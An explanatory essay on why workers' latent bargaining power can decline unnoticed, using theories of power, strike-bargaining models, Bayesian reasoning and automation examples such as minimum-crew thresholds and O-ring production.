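# Why declining popular bargaining power is hard to perceive before it is gone

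## Power that rests on the ability to refuse

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party than that party would otherwise give. Workers and citizens have much of theirs because employers and governments need their labour, taxes, military service and everyday obedience to rules. Withdrawing any of these is non-cooperation. Leverage is the bargaining power people have because their refusal to cooperate would hurt the other party. It does not require an actual refusal. Leverage that people hold without using it, such as the threat of a strike nobody has called, is latent leverage.

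In a small bakery, only two people know how to run the ovens. The owner knows that if both stayed home on a Friday night, the shop would have nothing to sell on Saturday. So the owner seldom asks them to work Sundays and raises their pay before they complain, though nobody has made a threat. Now suppose the owner buys ovens that anyone can learn to run in a day. The two bakers come in as before, on the same pay and hours, but they have lost most of their leverage.

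States have depended on their people in a similar way, and the theory that rulers depend on obedience makes this a general principle. *Forces of Labor* (Silver, 2003), a history of labour unrest since 1870, describes how governments needed workers both in the factories and at the front as rivalry between the great powers grew in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. That need gave workers more bargaining power against their own states. Workers used some of this power in open and militant conflict, and governments expanded workers' rights as citizens and employees to secure their loyalty.

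But open refusal is uncommon. Official statistics recorded 30 major work stoppages in the United States in 2025, and a Cornell University tracker that includes smaller ones recorded 303, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) puts the number of workers represented by unions at 16.5 million. Most of those workers went through the year without testing what a strike would achieve. If their leverage shrank in that time, no event marked the change, and a failed strike some years later may be the first clear sign.

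### A capacity, used or not

A group can have power without using it. The philosopher Peter Morriss called the mistake of treating unused power as no power the exercise fallacy. *Power* (Lukes, 2021) builds on Morriss's work and defines having power as being able to make or receive a change, or to resist one. On this definition, a claim about power is conditional. "The dockers are powerful" means something like "if the dockers stopped work, the port would close, and the shipping companies would pay a good deal to reopen it." That can be true even in a year when no docker stops work.

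Lukes finds the fallacy among American political scientists such as Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby, who equated power with winning disputed decisions. A researcher who studied labour this way would see only the open conflicts and would miss the power of a workforce so well placed that its employer never dared provoke it.

The vehicle fallacy is the opposite error of equating power with the resources that go into using it. Lukes's example is the United States in Vietnam, which had military superiority but could not get the outcome it wanted. A union's strike fund and membership list are resources in this sense. The political theorist Keith Dowding objects that this is not a fallacy if the resources are measured properly. The disagreement matters in practice because resources are nearly all that anyone can count while power is not being used. Lukes grants that counting them can give a clue to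 power. A proper measure of a strike fund would surely have to compare it with how long the employer can hold out, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

Neither position makes latent leverage easy to assess. Lukes points out that any judgment about whether a group could bring about an outcome is fallible until the group has done it, because it rests on guesses about situations that have not occurred. Judging a group's total power, or whether that power is growing or shrinking, is harder still. One of his examples is whether trade union power is in decline. To answer that, one must decide what counts as power and which outcomes matter most. If a union can still win pay rises but can no longer stop job cuts, two people could agree on every fact about it and disagree about whether it has declined.

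Some scholars have concluded from difficulties like these that the concept of power is of little use. The sociologist Bruno Latour, whom Lukes quotes, argued that "power" merely labels what needs explaining, namely why other people obey. Lukes replies, following Morriss, that people need estimates of what others can do to them or for them. They carry maps of one another's powers in their heads, mostly as tacit knowledge. These maps also best explain how unused power has effects. An employer who concedes without a strike is responding to an estimate of what the workers could do, which may be out of date and therefore too high or too low.

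The political scientist Carl Friedrich described the same process in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. People who are subject to someone's influence foresee the reaction they would provoke and adjust their conduct beforehand, so the influence leaves little outward trace. Friedrich illustrated this with Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how far public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich answered that Crowe had overlooked how officials discussed, almost daily, how Parliament and the public would take each move. Even from a senior post inside the Foreign Office, Crowe underestimated the public's influence because he counted only the times it had forced a reversal.

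The stronger a threat is, the less often anyone needs to carry it out, provided the other side recognises its strength. An employer who is sure that a strike would be ruinous will settle early. Friedrich suggested a way to detect this kind of influence: if someone has forced a decision-maker to reverse a decision even once or twice, they probably influence many other decisions too. But a reversal is evidence only about the year in which it happened. A union that shut down a plant in 1985 may have been treated with respect for decades afterwards, but the shutdown would be little evidence of whether it could do the same again.

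### Where workers' power comes from

Whether such a union could repeat its success depends on the source of its strength. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished "associational" power, which workers gain by forming collective organisations, from "structural" power, which results simply from their location in the economic system. He counted both tight labour markets and strategic positions within key industries as sources of structural power, and Silver named these marketplace and workplace bargaining power, respectively.

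Scarcity helps workers when few others have their skills, when unemployment is low, or when they can live for a time on something other than wages. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) explains that employers pay more to keep employees who could easily find another job, because losing them would mean training costs. This can happen without anyone making a demand, which makes it a pure case of Friedrich's rule.

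The power workers get from their position depends on how far the damage from a stoppage spreads. On an assembly line, a few people at one station can halt the entire plant. A strike at a factory that makes a key part can halt every factory that needs the part, and a rail strike can shut down companies that keep no stock and rely on just-in-time deliveries. Silver adds that in countries that depend on one main export, fairly small groups of dock, rail or airport workers have been able to disrupt the national economy. These workers don't need to be scarce or highly skilled to have this power, because the work downstream can't continue without theirs.

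Organisation means unions above all, but Wright also includes political parties, works councils and worker representatives on company boards. Even a large, well-placed workforce may be unable to act together without some organisation. Membership is the usual measure, but Schmalz and colleagues warn that it is incomplete, because a union also needs money, competent staff and members willing to act as well as pay dues. They hold that organisation can make up for some weakness in scarcity and position but cannot fully replace them.

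Later writers have added other sources of power, including public support and what Schmalz and colleagues call institutional power, meaning legal rights and established bargaining procedures. Workers can rely on these rights and procedures even after their other sources of power have weakened. This helps them, but it also makes the decline harder to see, because decent terms may continue for years under rules that an earlier, stronger generation won.

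Automation acts directly on scarcity and position. A machine that does the work of a rare skill makes the skill less valuable, and a machine at a critical point in production replaces a person who could have stopped the line. Automation doesn't affect organisation at first. The day after the machine arrives, the union has the same members, funds and contract, though membership may fall later if jobs disappear. But the best-known statistics measure organisation. Unions represented 23% of American workers in 1983 and 11% in 2025, according to official figures reported by Axios. No equally familiar yearly figure measures how much of a company's output its workers could stop.

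In the United States, employers may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay and conditions. OnLabor's *Automation as Retaliation* describes the law as ambiguous on whether they may also permanently replace strikers with machines during the strike. Unions have sometimes negotiated contracts that limit the harm from automation in advance. In the 1960s longshore unions accepted mechanisation of the docks in exchange for employment security, and more recently screenwriters, actors and casino workers have won protections against AI.

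New technology can strengthen some of the three sources of workers' power while weakening others. The assembly line made craft skills less scarce and filled factories with people whom existing unions struggled to absorb. Silver writes that observers in the early twentieth century were sure it would end labour movements. But it also gave workers on the line an unprecedented ability to halt production, which the mass unions of the following decades used. Scholars came to regard the assembly line as a source of workers' strength only after those unions had succeeded. Silver suggests that just-in-time production may also strengthen workers, although many of her contemporaries counted it among the causes of labour's decline.

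### Decline, evidence and belief

The assembly-line case shows why it is necessary to ask separately whether workers' power is shrinking, whether anyone can tell, and whether people believe it is. Whether power is shrinking depends on what would happen if people refused to cooperate, which has a definite answer even when nobody knows it. Whether anyone can tell depends on the evidence available to workers, employers and outsiders before a refusal takes place. People's beliefs can differ from both the facts and the available evidence. The early observers of the assembly line firmly believed that workers' power was declining while one important source of it was growing.

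Bargaining power that is rarely used produces few events, so its loss produces few as well. Contracts, pay and union membership can hold steady after workers stop being scarce or lose a strategic position, and people who judge by those signs will keep believing they have power they have lost. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that people will lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. It also gives a reason why this loss would be easy to overlook. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and thought, which is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen institutions without that need.

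The main rival explanation is that people see the decline but cannot, or will not, do anything about it. Recent American polling supports this. In August 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 39% of Americans expected unions to become weaker and 27% expected them to become stronger, compared with 36% and 34% in 2023. Even union members were pessimistic, with 45% expecting weaker unions and 33% stronger ones, Gallup reports. Most Americans also regard the fall in union membership as bad for working people, and 43% of nonunion workers would vote to unionise their workplace, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2026). An Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found that 51% of workers expected the use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly owners and executives, while 6% expected most or all of the gains to go to workers.

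Such people might also fail to act. Axios estimates in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that about 130 million American workers have no union to bargain over AI for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even people who noticed a general loss of influence might fail to coordinate against it, because companies that gained from replacing workers could use their wealth to sway the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

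But the polls mostly concern organisation, the source of power whose decline is public knowledge. Someone can expect unions in general to weaken and still overestimate what a strike at their own plant would achieve. The answers also seem to follow politics. The share of Democrats expecting stronger unions fell by 16 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share of Republicans hardly moved, which would be odd if both groups were simply describing the labour market. So the rival explanation looks strong for the long fall in membership but much less secure for scarcity and position, where changes are less visible.

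The two explanations also predict different behavior in strikes. Workers who knew that their leverage had gone would mostly avoid striking or would strike with modest aims, while those who had not noticed would strike expecting to win. To tell from a lost strike which explanation is right, one has to know what the strikers and their leaders believed beforehand, since unions sometimes strike when they expect to lose, out of principle or because they have no better option.

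## Why a lack of strikes does not show who is stronger

Two workplaces can each go ten years without a strike while workers in one receive half of what the business earns and workers in the other receive a fifth. In bargaining theory, the terms of a settlement depend on what would happen during a strike, so if that changes, the terms can change even though no one walks out.

### How a settlement divides the money

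Suppose that an employer and its workers together produce a surplus S each year, meaning the revenue left after all costs except labour. Each side also has a fallback, which is what it receives while there is no agreement. The workers' fallback, d_w, might be strike pay or wages from a temporary job. The employer's fallback, d_f, is whatever it can still earn during a stoppage, for example by selling from stock. Reaching an agreement is therefore worth S − d_w − d_f to the two sides together. If they split that gain equally, the workers receive

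d_w + (S − d_w − d_f)/2.

Cramton and Tracy's *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (2003) uses the same rule, under which the union gets what it would have during the dispute plus half of the gain from ending it. The rule comes from a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie and both would rather eat it sooner. They split it equally only if they are equally patient.

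Let S be 100 and both fallbacks be 10. The gain from agreeing is 80, so the workers receive 10 + 40 = 50. Now suppose the employer installs equipment that a few managers can run by themselves, as Shell's managers did during a refinery strike. This raises the employer's fallback to 70. The gain from agreeing shrinks to 20, and the workers receive 10 + 10 = 20. The workers' skills, union and fallback have not changed, and there is no strike in either case.

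Wage figures do not show a loss of leverage immediately, because a contract fixes pay for years. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, examined 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers, and found that the average contract ran for 2.7 years. American labour law also keeps the old terms in force after a contract expires, until the talks reach an impasse. So the workers in the example can keep receiving 50 well after a new bargain would have given them 20.

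An employer who knew that its fallback had risen to 70 would have a reason to push for new terms, since it keeps only 50 under the old contract. It could lock the workers out, but lockouts occurred in only 0.4% of the negotiations. Cramton and Tracy suggest that employers avoided them because a company can face heavy liability if the labour board rules against it, because 21 states paid unemployment benefits to locked-out workers, and because a company needs its workers' cooperation afterwards. These are reasons to delay a lockout more than to rule it out permanently. Some employers get pay cuts without a stoppage by threatening layoffs.

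A strike can end this protection. After an impasse, the employer no longer has to honour the expired terms when the strikers return. A union's contract might pay 50 when its current strength would win only 20. The union can keep the 50 for a while by staying at work, but may lose it by striking. Leaders who understand this will avoid striking, and to outsiders their union will look so strong that the employer avoids provoking it.

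### Why strikes happen at all

In the example, both sides knew all the numbers. The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that most strikes result from faulty negotiation, and the reasoning behind this view became known as Hicks's paradox. Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quotes John Kennan's version of the paradox: if a theory could predict when a strike would occur and how it would end, the two sides could agree on that ending in advance and avoid the losses. With both fallbacks at 10, a strike lasting a tenth of the year would destroy 8 of the surplus. On the first day, the two sides could instead adopt whatever division the strike would have led to and share the 8 as well.

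Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) attribute to Hicks the view that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible", except that unions must strike now and then to keep management convinced of their power. Hicks wrote that "weapons grow rusty if unused" (quoted in Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020, *Why Are There Strikes?*). If he was right, a long period without strikes can weaken a union, because members who have never struck may be unable to organise a large strike.

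Since the 1980s, most economists who explain strikes as rational have relied on private information, meaning something one side of a negotiation knows and the other does not. An employer usually knows better than the union what it can afford to pay, and the union cannot rely on its word because it has every reason to understate the amount. But a strike costs a prosperous employer more than a struggling one, so an employer's willingness to endure a strike is believable evidence that it cannot pay.

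*Learning from Strike* (Tournadre and Villeval, 2001) uses a version of this theory that is simple enough to solve by hand. It is a screening model, in which the uninformed side makes a demand that different kinds of opponent will answer differently. The employer's business is worth 100 in good times and 30 in bad times. The union knows that the chance of good times is 0.7, but only the employer knows whether times are good or bad. The union makes one demand. If the employer refuses, there is a strike and both sides get nothing.

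An employer will accept a demand of 30 in good times or bad. An employer in bad times will reject anything higher, so a union that asks for more than 30 might as well ask for the full 100, or slightly less. That demand succeeds seven times in ten and is worth 70 on average, which is more than 30, so the union makes it, and a strike follows in three cases out of ten. Neither side has miscalculated, because the union accepts the risk of a strike to avoid letting every prosperous employer pay as little as a poor one.

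More generally, the union should ask for 100 whenever it puts the chance of good times above 0.3. If it is certain that the business is worth 100, or certain that it is worth 30, it will demand that amount and never strike. Strikes occur only when the union is unsure, so a lack of strikes can accompany either the highest pay in the model or the lowest.

Other unions also learn from a strike. Suppose another union later bargains with a similar employer, whose fortunes have a correlation of 0.8 with the first employer's. If the union sees a strike in the first dispute, it should lower its estimate of the chance of good times from 0.7 to 0.14 and ask for only 30. If it sees a settlement, it should raise the estimate to 0.94 and ask for 100. Averaged over both cases, its own risk of a strike falls from 30% to about 4%. *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* (Tracy,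 1986) models a single union learning this way during a dispute. The union makes a series of falling demands, and each refusal rules out the most profitable employers it might have been facing.

In all these models, only the employer knows how profitable it is, but both sides know how much each would lose from a strike. The models therefore leave out the difficulty of judging leverage. But the same reasoning works if the employer's fallback is the secret instead. Return to the surplus of 100 and the workers' fallback of 10, and suppose that the union again makes a single demand, but only the employer knows whether its own fallback is 10 or 70. An employer with the low fallback will accept any demand up to 90, and one with the high fallback will accept at most 30, so a demand for 30 is safe. A demand for 90 gets the workers 90 if the union still has its leverage and only their fallback of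 10 if it does not. It is the better choice if the chance that the leverage survives is above one in four.

So a union that puts this chance at only 30% still does better, on average, by making the high demand, which is worth 34 to it. Its leaders may reasonably strike even if they think they have probably lost their leverage. This makes it harder to treat lost strikes as evidence that workers failed to notice a decline, even before allowing for negotiators' tendency to make self-serving judgements.

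Chun and colleagues doubt that secrets about profit are large enough to cause many strikes. An employer that could not pay could open its books to prove it. Once the poorest employers did so, the next poorest would want to as well, until keeping the books closed became a sign of wealth. A union can also learn much about a company's condition from members who work there every day. Chun and colleagues concede that some uncertainty would survive, since accounts do not establish what a business is worth to its owners. Their objection is weaker when the secret is the employer's fallback if talks fail, because accounts do not show how long managers could run a plant without its workforce.

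### Testing the explanation

The private-information theory predicts more strikes where unions are less certain about the employer's finances. Tracy tested this on 1,319 contract negotiations in American manufacturing from 1973 to 1977, of which 15% led to a strike. He could not observe how uncertain unions were, so he used investors' uncertainty instead, measured by how much each company's share price moved over 250 trading days. He separated movements that followed the whole stock market from those particular to the company. An employer has no special knowledge of the national economy, so under the theory only uncertainty about the company itself should have much effect on strikes.

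The results broadly fit. When company-specific uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, a moderate difference between companies, the chance of a strike was 2.5 percentage points higher. The same difference in market-wide uncertainty went with an increase of 1.2 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Strikes, which averaged 50 days, also lasted about eight days longer at the more uncertain companies. But the evidence is indirect, because a company with a volatile share price may be closing plants or changing its managers, and either could provoke a strike even if the company had no secret about its profits. Chun and colleagues also report that later work found no such link in the United States in the 1980s and the opposite link in Japan.

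The theory also predicts that long strikes should end in lower wages than short ones, because the employers who hold out longest are the ones least able to pay. Using values chosen to resemble American bargaining, Cramton and Tracy calculate that wages should fall by about 3% for every 100 days of strike. They note that Sheena McConnell's 1989 study of American contracts found such a decline, but David Card's 1990 study of Canadian contracts found no systematic link between wages and strike outcomes. Card's finding is a serious problem for the theory, because if the length of a strike is unrelated to the settlement, it is hard to maintain that the strike revealed what the employer could afford.

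Strike figures leave out most disputes. Of the 5,002 negotiations that Cramton and Tracy studied, 57% involved a dispute, but only 10% involved a strike. In 47%, workers stayed on the job under the expired contract, which is called a holdout. During a holdout, workers can pressure the employer by working to rule, which means doing only what the contract requires. Customers may also hesitate to place orders until there is a new agreement. The share of negotiations with any kind of dispute varied much less from year to year than the share with a strike. When strikes became rarer, it was mostly because unions chose holdouts instead.

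In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union strikes if the wage in its old contract is below a cutoff and otherwise holds out. The cutoff depends partly on how much production a strike would stop, so it falls when the employer becomes better able to operate without the strikers. Their formula and illustrative values show what a loss of leverage would look like, though they do not test the model statistically.

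In this example, the workforce's output is worth 100 on average, the old wage is 43, and strikers can earn 35 elsewhere. A holdout reduces production by 6% and a strike reduces it by 25%. The cutoff is about 44, just above the old wage, so the union strikes when it has a dispute, and an employer of average value settles at 47.5. If new equipment reduces the production lost in a strike from 25% to 10%, the cutoff falls to about 37. The union then holds out instead and settles with the same employer at 46, whereas a strike would have earned it only 40. The damage the union can do by striking has fallen by more than half, and the visible results are fewer strikes and a 3% drop in pay.

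Even a strike that happens can be hard to interpret. Tournadre and Villeval had 68 engineering students in Lyon play their bargaining game for money, in fixed groups of four, over 20 rounds. In each group, one pair bargained and then the other did. In nine groups, the second pair's "union" learned before bargaining what the first union had believed, demanded and received. In the other eight, it learned only what the first union had received.

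Learning reduced the strike rate from 38% in the opening negotiation to 29% in the later one among groups with full information, and from 43% to 38% among the rest. But the theory had predicted a fall to about 4%. The rate stayed higher partly because "employers" often refused demands they could have afforded, apparently because they thought them unfair. Such refusals account for 96 of the 251 strikes in the experiment. A union that knew only that an earlier union had received nothing could not tell whether that employer had been poor or stubborn, or whether the demand had been greedy. Students dividing a sum over a computer are in a very different position from workers with mortgages, but outsiders who read in the news that a strike has collapsed have the same difficulty working out why.

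### Strikes between informed sides

Private information is not the only possible cause of strikes, so a strike does not necessarily show that either side was unsure of something. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, proved that strikes can occur even when the union and the employer are both rational and know everything relevant. In their model the two sides take turns making offers, and in each period without an agreement the union decides whether to strike or work under the old contract. Some equilibria, which are sets of plans that neither side would want to depart from given the other's, include several periods of strikes before the two sides settle.

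The model has many equilibria because the value of a threat depends on what each side expects the other to do. An employer who expects a strike after every refusal will pay more than one who expects the union to keep working, and either expectation can sustain itself. Chun and colleagues object that the model's plans are unrealistically complicated and that it allows so many outcomes that it predicts almost nothing. That is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation of actual strikes, but it still shows that two unions with identical fallbacks can get different wages without anyone being misinformed.

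Chun and colleagues reach the same result more simply, by considering how a strike affects future spending. In their model, both sides spend money before every negotiation to prepare for a possible strike, and a union that loses a strike dissolves, which ends the spending. A strike becomes worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds its cost. Suppose that a strike costs the two sides 40 in total, that preparations cost them 10 a year, and that both value next year's money at 90% of this year's. If the union has a 70% chance of winning, the expected saving is 27 and the sides settle. If its chance drops to 40%, the saving is 54 and they fight. Here a decline in the union's strength causes a strike even though both sides foresaw the decline.

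That is the reverse of the cutoff for holdouts, where weakness kept the union at work. Other theories also disagree about whether a loss of leverage leads to more strikes or fewer. According to the joint-cost theory, the two sides take more care to avoid strikes that would cost them more in total. In the example at the start of this section, the rise in the employer's fallback cut the total cost of a year-long strike from 80 to 20, so the theory would predict more strikes after the workers lost their leverage. But Pantsios and Polachek (2017) describe the evidence for the theory as contradictory and argue that much depends on whose costs change. *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes* similarly notes that government payments to strikers, which improve the workers' fallback, could prolong strikes or persuade the employer to settle early. A falling number of strikes could therefore accompany either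 a gain or a loss in workers' leverage.

### What ten quiet years are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can roughly measure how little a period without strikes reveals. Suppose an observer starts out thinking a union is equally likely to be weak or strong. A strong union has a 0.95 chance of going a year without a strike, and a weak union, which has less to gain from striking, has a 0.97 chance. These figures are invented, but strikes are rare enough that similar figures are plausible.

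Each quiet year multiplies the odds that the union is weak by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02. Ten quiet years multiply them by 1.23, which raises the probability that it is weak from 50% to only 55%. If weak unions were instead more likely to strike, as in the model where a lost strike destroys the union, the two figures would swap and ten quiet years would lower the probability to 45%. An observer who does not know which theory is right therefore learns almost nothing about the union's strength from a decade without strikes.

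A failed strike is much stronger evidence than a year without a strike. If strong unions have a 5% chance of striking each year and lose 12% of their strikes, while weak ones have a 3% chance and lose 80%, then the yearly chance of a failed strike is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 for a strong union and 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024 for a weak one. A failed strike is four times as likely if the union is weak, so seeing one raises the odds that it is weak from even to four to one, a probability of 80%. It would take about 67 years without a strike to move the estimate as far.

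The calculation assumes that the union was either weak or strong throughout, but a union's strength can change. Suppose a union has just won a major strike, so everyone is sure it is strong, and each year there is a 5% chance that it becomes weak and stays weak. After ten years, the probability that it is weak has risen to 40% from the passage of time alone. The absence of strikes in those years adds only about 3 points. An observer who waits for an event before changing the estimate will still think the union is strong.

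The result depends on the gap between 0.95 and 0.97, and a wider gap would make quiet years more informative. If strong unions struck every other year, ten years without a strike would be strong evidence that a union was not strong. Some national unions that often hold short strikes may come close to this rate. But in Cramton and Tracy's data on large American contracts, only one negotiation in ten led to a strike, and negotiations came years apart.

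### When the employer does not know either

In practice, an employer may have only a guess about its own fallback, although so far we have treated it as known. A company that has not had a strike in 20 years does not know whether its managers could run the machines for a month, whether its drivers would cross a picket line, or how soon its customers would leave. Chun and colleagues observe that strikes can result when either side overestimates its chance of winning. An employer can also underestimate its chance, and then no strike occurs to correct the error. If its fallback has risen to 70 but it still believes the figure is 10, it will go on agreeing to pay 50, and the workers will have no reason to suspect that their threat no longer has a basis.

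How long a threat can outlast its basis depends on what it would cost the employer to test it. Suppose the employer earns 50 a year under a contract with three years left, and could provoke a six-month stoppage. If its fallback is really 10 a year, it earns 5 during the stoppage instead of 25 and then returns to the old terms, so the test costs it 20. If its fallback is really 70 a year, it earns 35 during the stoppage and then 80 a year instead of 50, for a total gain of 85. On these numbers, the employer should provoke the stoppage if it thinks the chance of the higher fallback is above 19%, so even a modest suspicion that the threat has lost its basis would be enough reason to test it.

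But a failed experiment usually costs more than the lost production. If it would also drive away customers worth 200, the employer should hold back until it is at least 72% sure that the union can no longer hurt it. An employer that thinks this is probably true, but is less sure than that, would still pay the old wage. Workers who have lost their leverage can therefore keep its benefits for longer if the business's customers are impatient than if they will wait. This protection disappears if the employer gets a low-risk way to check, such as a storm or an epidemic that keeps most of the staff at home while the plant runs.

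A union's past victory can deter an employer from testing its strength, just as the expense of a strike can. Chun and colleagues describe a model by Vicente Calabuig and Gonzalo Olcina in which some unions are tough and strike unless they get nearly everything, while ordinary unions may imitate them to get better offers later. All the strikes come early in the relationship, because once a union has resisted for long enough, the employer concludes that it is tough and gives in from then on. The reputation is permanent because a union's type cannot change in the model. Chun and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since real reputations wear out. But a reputation wears out only if someone has reason to doubt it, and an employer who has avoided every fight since an old defeat may never find a reason.

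## How automation can remove strike power late and suddenly

New equipment improves an employer's fallback if it lets the business keep earning during a strike. In some workplaces this happens gradually, as one might expect, and automating a third of the work removes about a third of the workers' power to stop it. In others, machines can replace most of the workers while those who remain keep all of their power to halt production, until one more machine removes it.

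### The minimum crew

A hypothetical plant has 100 tasks, each of which needs one worker. It produces nothing unless people or machines perform all 100, which makes each one a bottleneck task. The minimum crew, the smallest number of people who can keep an operation running during a strike, is therefore 100. Managers could cover only 20 of the tasks, leaving 80 undone, so a strike stops all production.

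The company then automates 40 of the 100 tasks. The minimum crew falls to 60, and a strike still stops everything because there are only 20 managers to fill in. When only 30 tasks need people, the managers are still 10 short. When only 18 do, the managers can run the plant and a strike stops nothing. The workers lost their power when the company automated the 80th task, which cut the minimum crew from 21 to 20. Automating the first 79 had no effect on what a strike could do.

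Now suppose 100 people in a workshop each sew whole shirts at their own tables. Nobody's work depends on anyone else's, so each worker adds 1% of output. Managers can sew 20% of the usual number of shirts during a strike, so a strike stops 80% of output before automation, 40% once machines make 40% of the shirts, and 10% once they make 70%. The workers' strike power declines steadily, and anyone who counted the shirts could follow the decline.

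Pay also changes differently in the two places. Suppose each has a surplus of 100 a year, the machines cost nothing to run, and each striker could earn 0.1 elsewhere. The equal-split bargaining rule then gives the following results.

| Tasks that need people | Output a strike stops: plant | Pay per worker: plant | Output a strike stops: workshop | Pay per worker: workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.45 |
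| 60 | 100% | 0.88 | 40% | 0.38 |
| 30 | 100% | 1.72 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 18 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 |

The plant's workers can together claim about half the surplus for as long as they can stop production. As machines replace them, fewer workers share that half, so pay per worker triples while 70 of the 100 jobs disappear. Up to the 79th machine, a worker who judged the union's strength by pay would be right to conclude that it had never been stronger.

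Most real workplaces lie between these two. If the plant had five separate production lines with 20 tasks each, the managers could run one line, and a strike would stop 80% of output. If automation left 12 tasks on each line, they could still run only one. If it left six, they could run three, and a strike would stop 40%. Strike power would then decline in steps, some of them large.

Managers who can cover 20 tasks during a one-week strike may not be able to do so for three months, because they get tired, maintenance falls behind and their usual work goes undone. A union that can no longer stop a plant on the first day can therefore still have some power to wear it down, as strikes at refineries have shown.

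The employer can also reach the threshold without automating anything. When 30 tasks need people, training managers to cover ten more of them has the same effect on a strike as automating ten. No one loses a job, and the union has no new equipment to object to.

### What headcount leaves out

The 30 workers left in the plant can stop all of its output, while 60 in the shirt workshop can stop only 40% of its output. So a count of workers, or of jobs lost, is a poor guide to leverage unless one also knows how the tasks depend on each other.

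A strike by a few workers can stop many others from working, so counting only the strikers understates its reach. *The Hidden Effects of Company Strikes* (Hart and Singleton, 2026) examines disputes in British engineering and metalworking from 1920 to 1970 in which strikes left non-strikers without work. Hart and Singleton call this a neglected part of research on industrial relations.

A large workforce may have little leverage if a newcomer could learn its jobs in a morning, even if most of the workers belong to a union. Counting the jobs lost to automation is also a poor way to measure changes in strike power. TechTarget cites a 2022 study's finding that automation had eliminated as many as 627 of 13,000 dockworker jobs at the Los Angeles port complex, or nearly 5%. The number of containers the port could move if every dockworker went on strike might have changed by much more than 5% or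 not at all.

### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs that resemble the plant more than the workshop. It builds on a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer, who named it after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In that theory, output is the product of the quality of every task, so one very bad task ruins the whole. Gans and Goldfarb add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

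The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker with h hours and productivity a, who divides the time equally among n tasks, does each at quality ah/n. Output is therefore (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a job has four tasks and output is the product of their qualities. The worker has 4 units of quality to divide equally among the tasks that aren't automated, so they start at quality 1 on each task and output is 1. Machines do the automated tasks at quality 1 too. Automating one task raises output to about 2.4, and automating two raises it to 4. With three automated, output is still 4, because the worker does the one remaining task at quality 4. If no machine can do that task, a strike reduces its quality to zero, so output also falls to zero.

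Suppose next that machines can also do the last task, at the same quality θ as the others. Output is 4θ³ with the worker and θ⁴ without, so the employer loses θ³(4 − θ) if the worker leaves. That loss is 3 when θ is 1, 16 when θ is 2, and 27 when θ is 3, then falls to zero as θ rises to 4. As the machines steadily improve, the worker's bargaining power therefore grows for the first two thirds of the way and disappears over the last third. This calculation ignores the price of the machines, and Gans and Goldfarb are concerned with labour income more than with strikes. But in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans makes the closely related point that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may gain value even as the firm's outside option improves, which makes the effect on wages hard to predict.

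Some evidence supports the first half of this story. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment. Cashiers who scanned faster took longer over the payments, and the experiment supported the idea that automating part of a job leads people to put more effort into the rest. In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) found from job advertisements that employers asked for more detailed skills after automating. Neither study followed workers until a machine could do the remaining work too.

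Automation can also reduce the value of the remaining work from the start. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) models a firm that does not know which tasks its workers prefer. If that ignorance matters little, automating one task makes the others cheaper and reduces the surplus that workers generate, but if it matters a great deal, automation can increase the surplus. One therefore cannot assume the focus effect for every job.

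Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) took the Gans and Goldfarb paper as a further reason to doubt that labour's share of income would collapse. That doubt is reasonable while some bottleneck still needs a person, but not afterwards, when the same multiplication works against the workers.

### Why employers may automate in bundles

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the next. A firm may therefore adopt several machines at once, even though machine quality improves smoothly. Bargaining gives employers another reason to automate several tasks together. In the plant with 30 workers, automating five more tasks would reduce the workers' total claim on the surplus only from 51.5 to 51.25, because 25 people could still stop everything. Automating ten would reduce it to 2. An employer who understood this would see little reason to automate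 only five tasks and a strong reason to automate all ten.

The aleximas essay reaches a similar conclusion from wages alone. If automating a task costs $10 million and 19 other tasks in the same job still need a person, the employer still has to pay that person. If it is the only task left, the employer saves the whole wage. The essay therefore argues that long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, are more at risk than management consultants, although consultants score far higher on the usual indices of AI exposure. A reader commented that workers in jobs with many connected tasks will become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

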